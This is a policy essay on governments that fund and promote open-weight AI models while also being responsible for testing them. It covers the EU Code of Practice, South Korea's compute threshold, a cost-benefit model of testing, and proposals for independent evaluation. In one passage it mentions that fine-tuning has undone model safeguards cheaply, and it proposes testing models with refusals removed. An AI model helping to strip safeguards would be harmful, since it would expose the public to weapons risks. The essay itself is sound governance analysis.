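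Mistral has reportedly committed to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess the risk that their models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons or with cyberattacks. They must also choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model.

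The Code therefore links published weights, modification and weapons more directly than the other governments' texts do. If applied strictly, it could prevent some releases. In published experiments, attackers have undone even the best safeguards for about a hundred dollars, so a developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards could hardly call those safeguards robust. But signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and Meta declined to sign.

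South Korea's support is unusually direct. The government supplies chips and data to the competing teams in its national model project, including Upstage, the developer of Solar Open 100B. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Upstage reports training Solar on 19.7 trillion tokens, using 12 billion of its weights for each one. By the usual estimate, that took

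6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (19.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about one-seventieth of the threshold. Korea is thus paying for open models that its main safety rule is unlikely to cover.

The same separation appears in international declarations. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The United States and South Korea joined that statement, but China didn't. In Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories, including China, the EU and South Korea, endorsed open-source AI for the public. The United States and Britain didn't sign. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Paris text didn't address the specific problems of advanced models.

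| State | Form of support | Commitment on weapons | Treatment of released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Computing and research support; developers decide on release | Voluntary Accord on cyber, biological and chemical risks | Reportedly exempt from federal review |
| China | Official backing for open-source work, including credit at universities | Voluntary advice to exclude weapons data from training | Same service rules as closed models; guidance warns of malicious derivatives |
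| European Union | Public funding and lighter paperwork | Voluntary Code requires signatories to assess weapons and cyber risks of the most capable models | Signatories must consider fine-tuning and the method of release |
| South Korea | Chips and data for national models | Seoul statement; general risk duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | No separate threshold |

### Whether a promoter can judge its own developers

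A government that has invested money and prestige in a model has a motive to find it safe. Without making a false statement, it can choose easy tests, set the danger threshold just above the model's score, or decide that open models aren't advanced enough to test. The United States has published detailed tests of several Chinese open models while reportedly exempting its own from pre-release review. CAISI runs those tests and is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad.

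Competition strengthens a government's motive to let its developers publish open models, because if it stopped them, it could expect a foreign developer to publish something similar. *Beyond the Binary* compares Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, and DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general tests. General tests don't measure skill with weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous.

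A government that depends on open models could lose a lot if terrorists used one to make a biological weapon. Customers might abandon similar models and legislators might ban them, including those that had nothing to do with the attack. A worst-case test is a small burden compared with that.

How strongly this fear encourages testing depends on whether people would trace a disaster to the country's model. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *d* the chance that a test detects this, *q* the chance that a dangerous model causes a disaster that people trace to it, *L* the resulting loss to the national industry, and *B* the benefit of publishing the model. A government that cared only about its industry would gain

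*pd*(*qL* − *B*)

from testing, minus the cost of the test. Suppose *p* is 1 percent, *d* is 80 percent, *L* is $50 billion and *B* is $500 million. If *q* is 10 percent, testing is worth 0.008 × $4.5 billion, or $36 million. If *q* is only 0.5 percent, *qL* is $250 million, less than the benefit of publishing, and the government would do better not to know. These figures are invented, and real governments also care about their citizens' lives. But they show why reliable tracing of derivatives matters even before anything goes wrong. If altered models are hard to connect with their originals, the country that published the original has less reason to be careful.

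States have faced this conflict between promotion and oversight before. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split those functions between separate agencies after years of complaints that the commission favored promotion. The International Atomic Energy Agency still promotes peaceful nuclear energy while inspecting for its misuse, but its inspectors don't work for the country they inspect. A government that funds open models could likewise have them tested by an agency with no responsibility for the industry's success, and let foreign experts observe the tests.

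MacCarthy adds a diplomatic argument. The United States could require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to meet its safety standards before entering the American market. This would give Chinese developers a reason to accept common tests, and he thinks exempting open models gives up that leverage. The requirement would have to apply equally to American models, or Beijing would see it as a way to protect American companies.

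Governments could start with the models they fund. South Korea and the EU could require developers to have their models tested with refusals removed as a condition of funding, which would not need a new law. They would have a stronger duty to do so than a government that merely encourages openness, because a state that instructs a company to publish a model would find it harder to argue that the release was a private decision.
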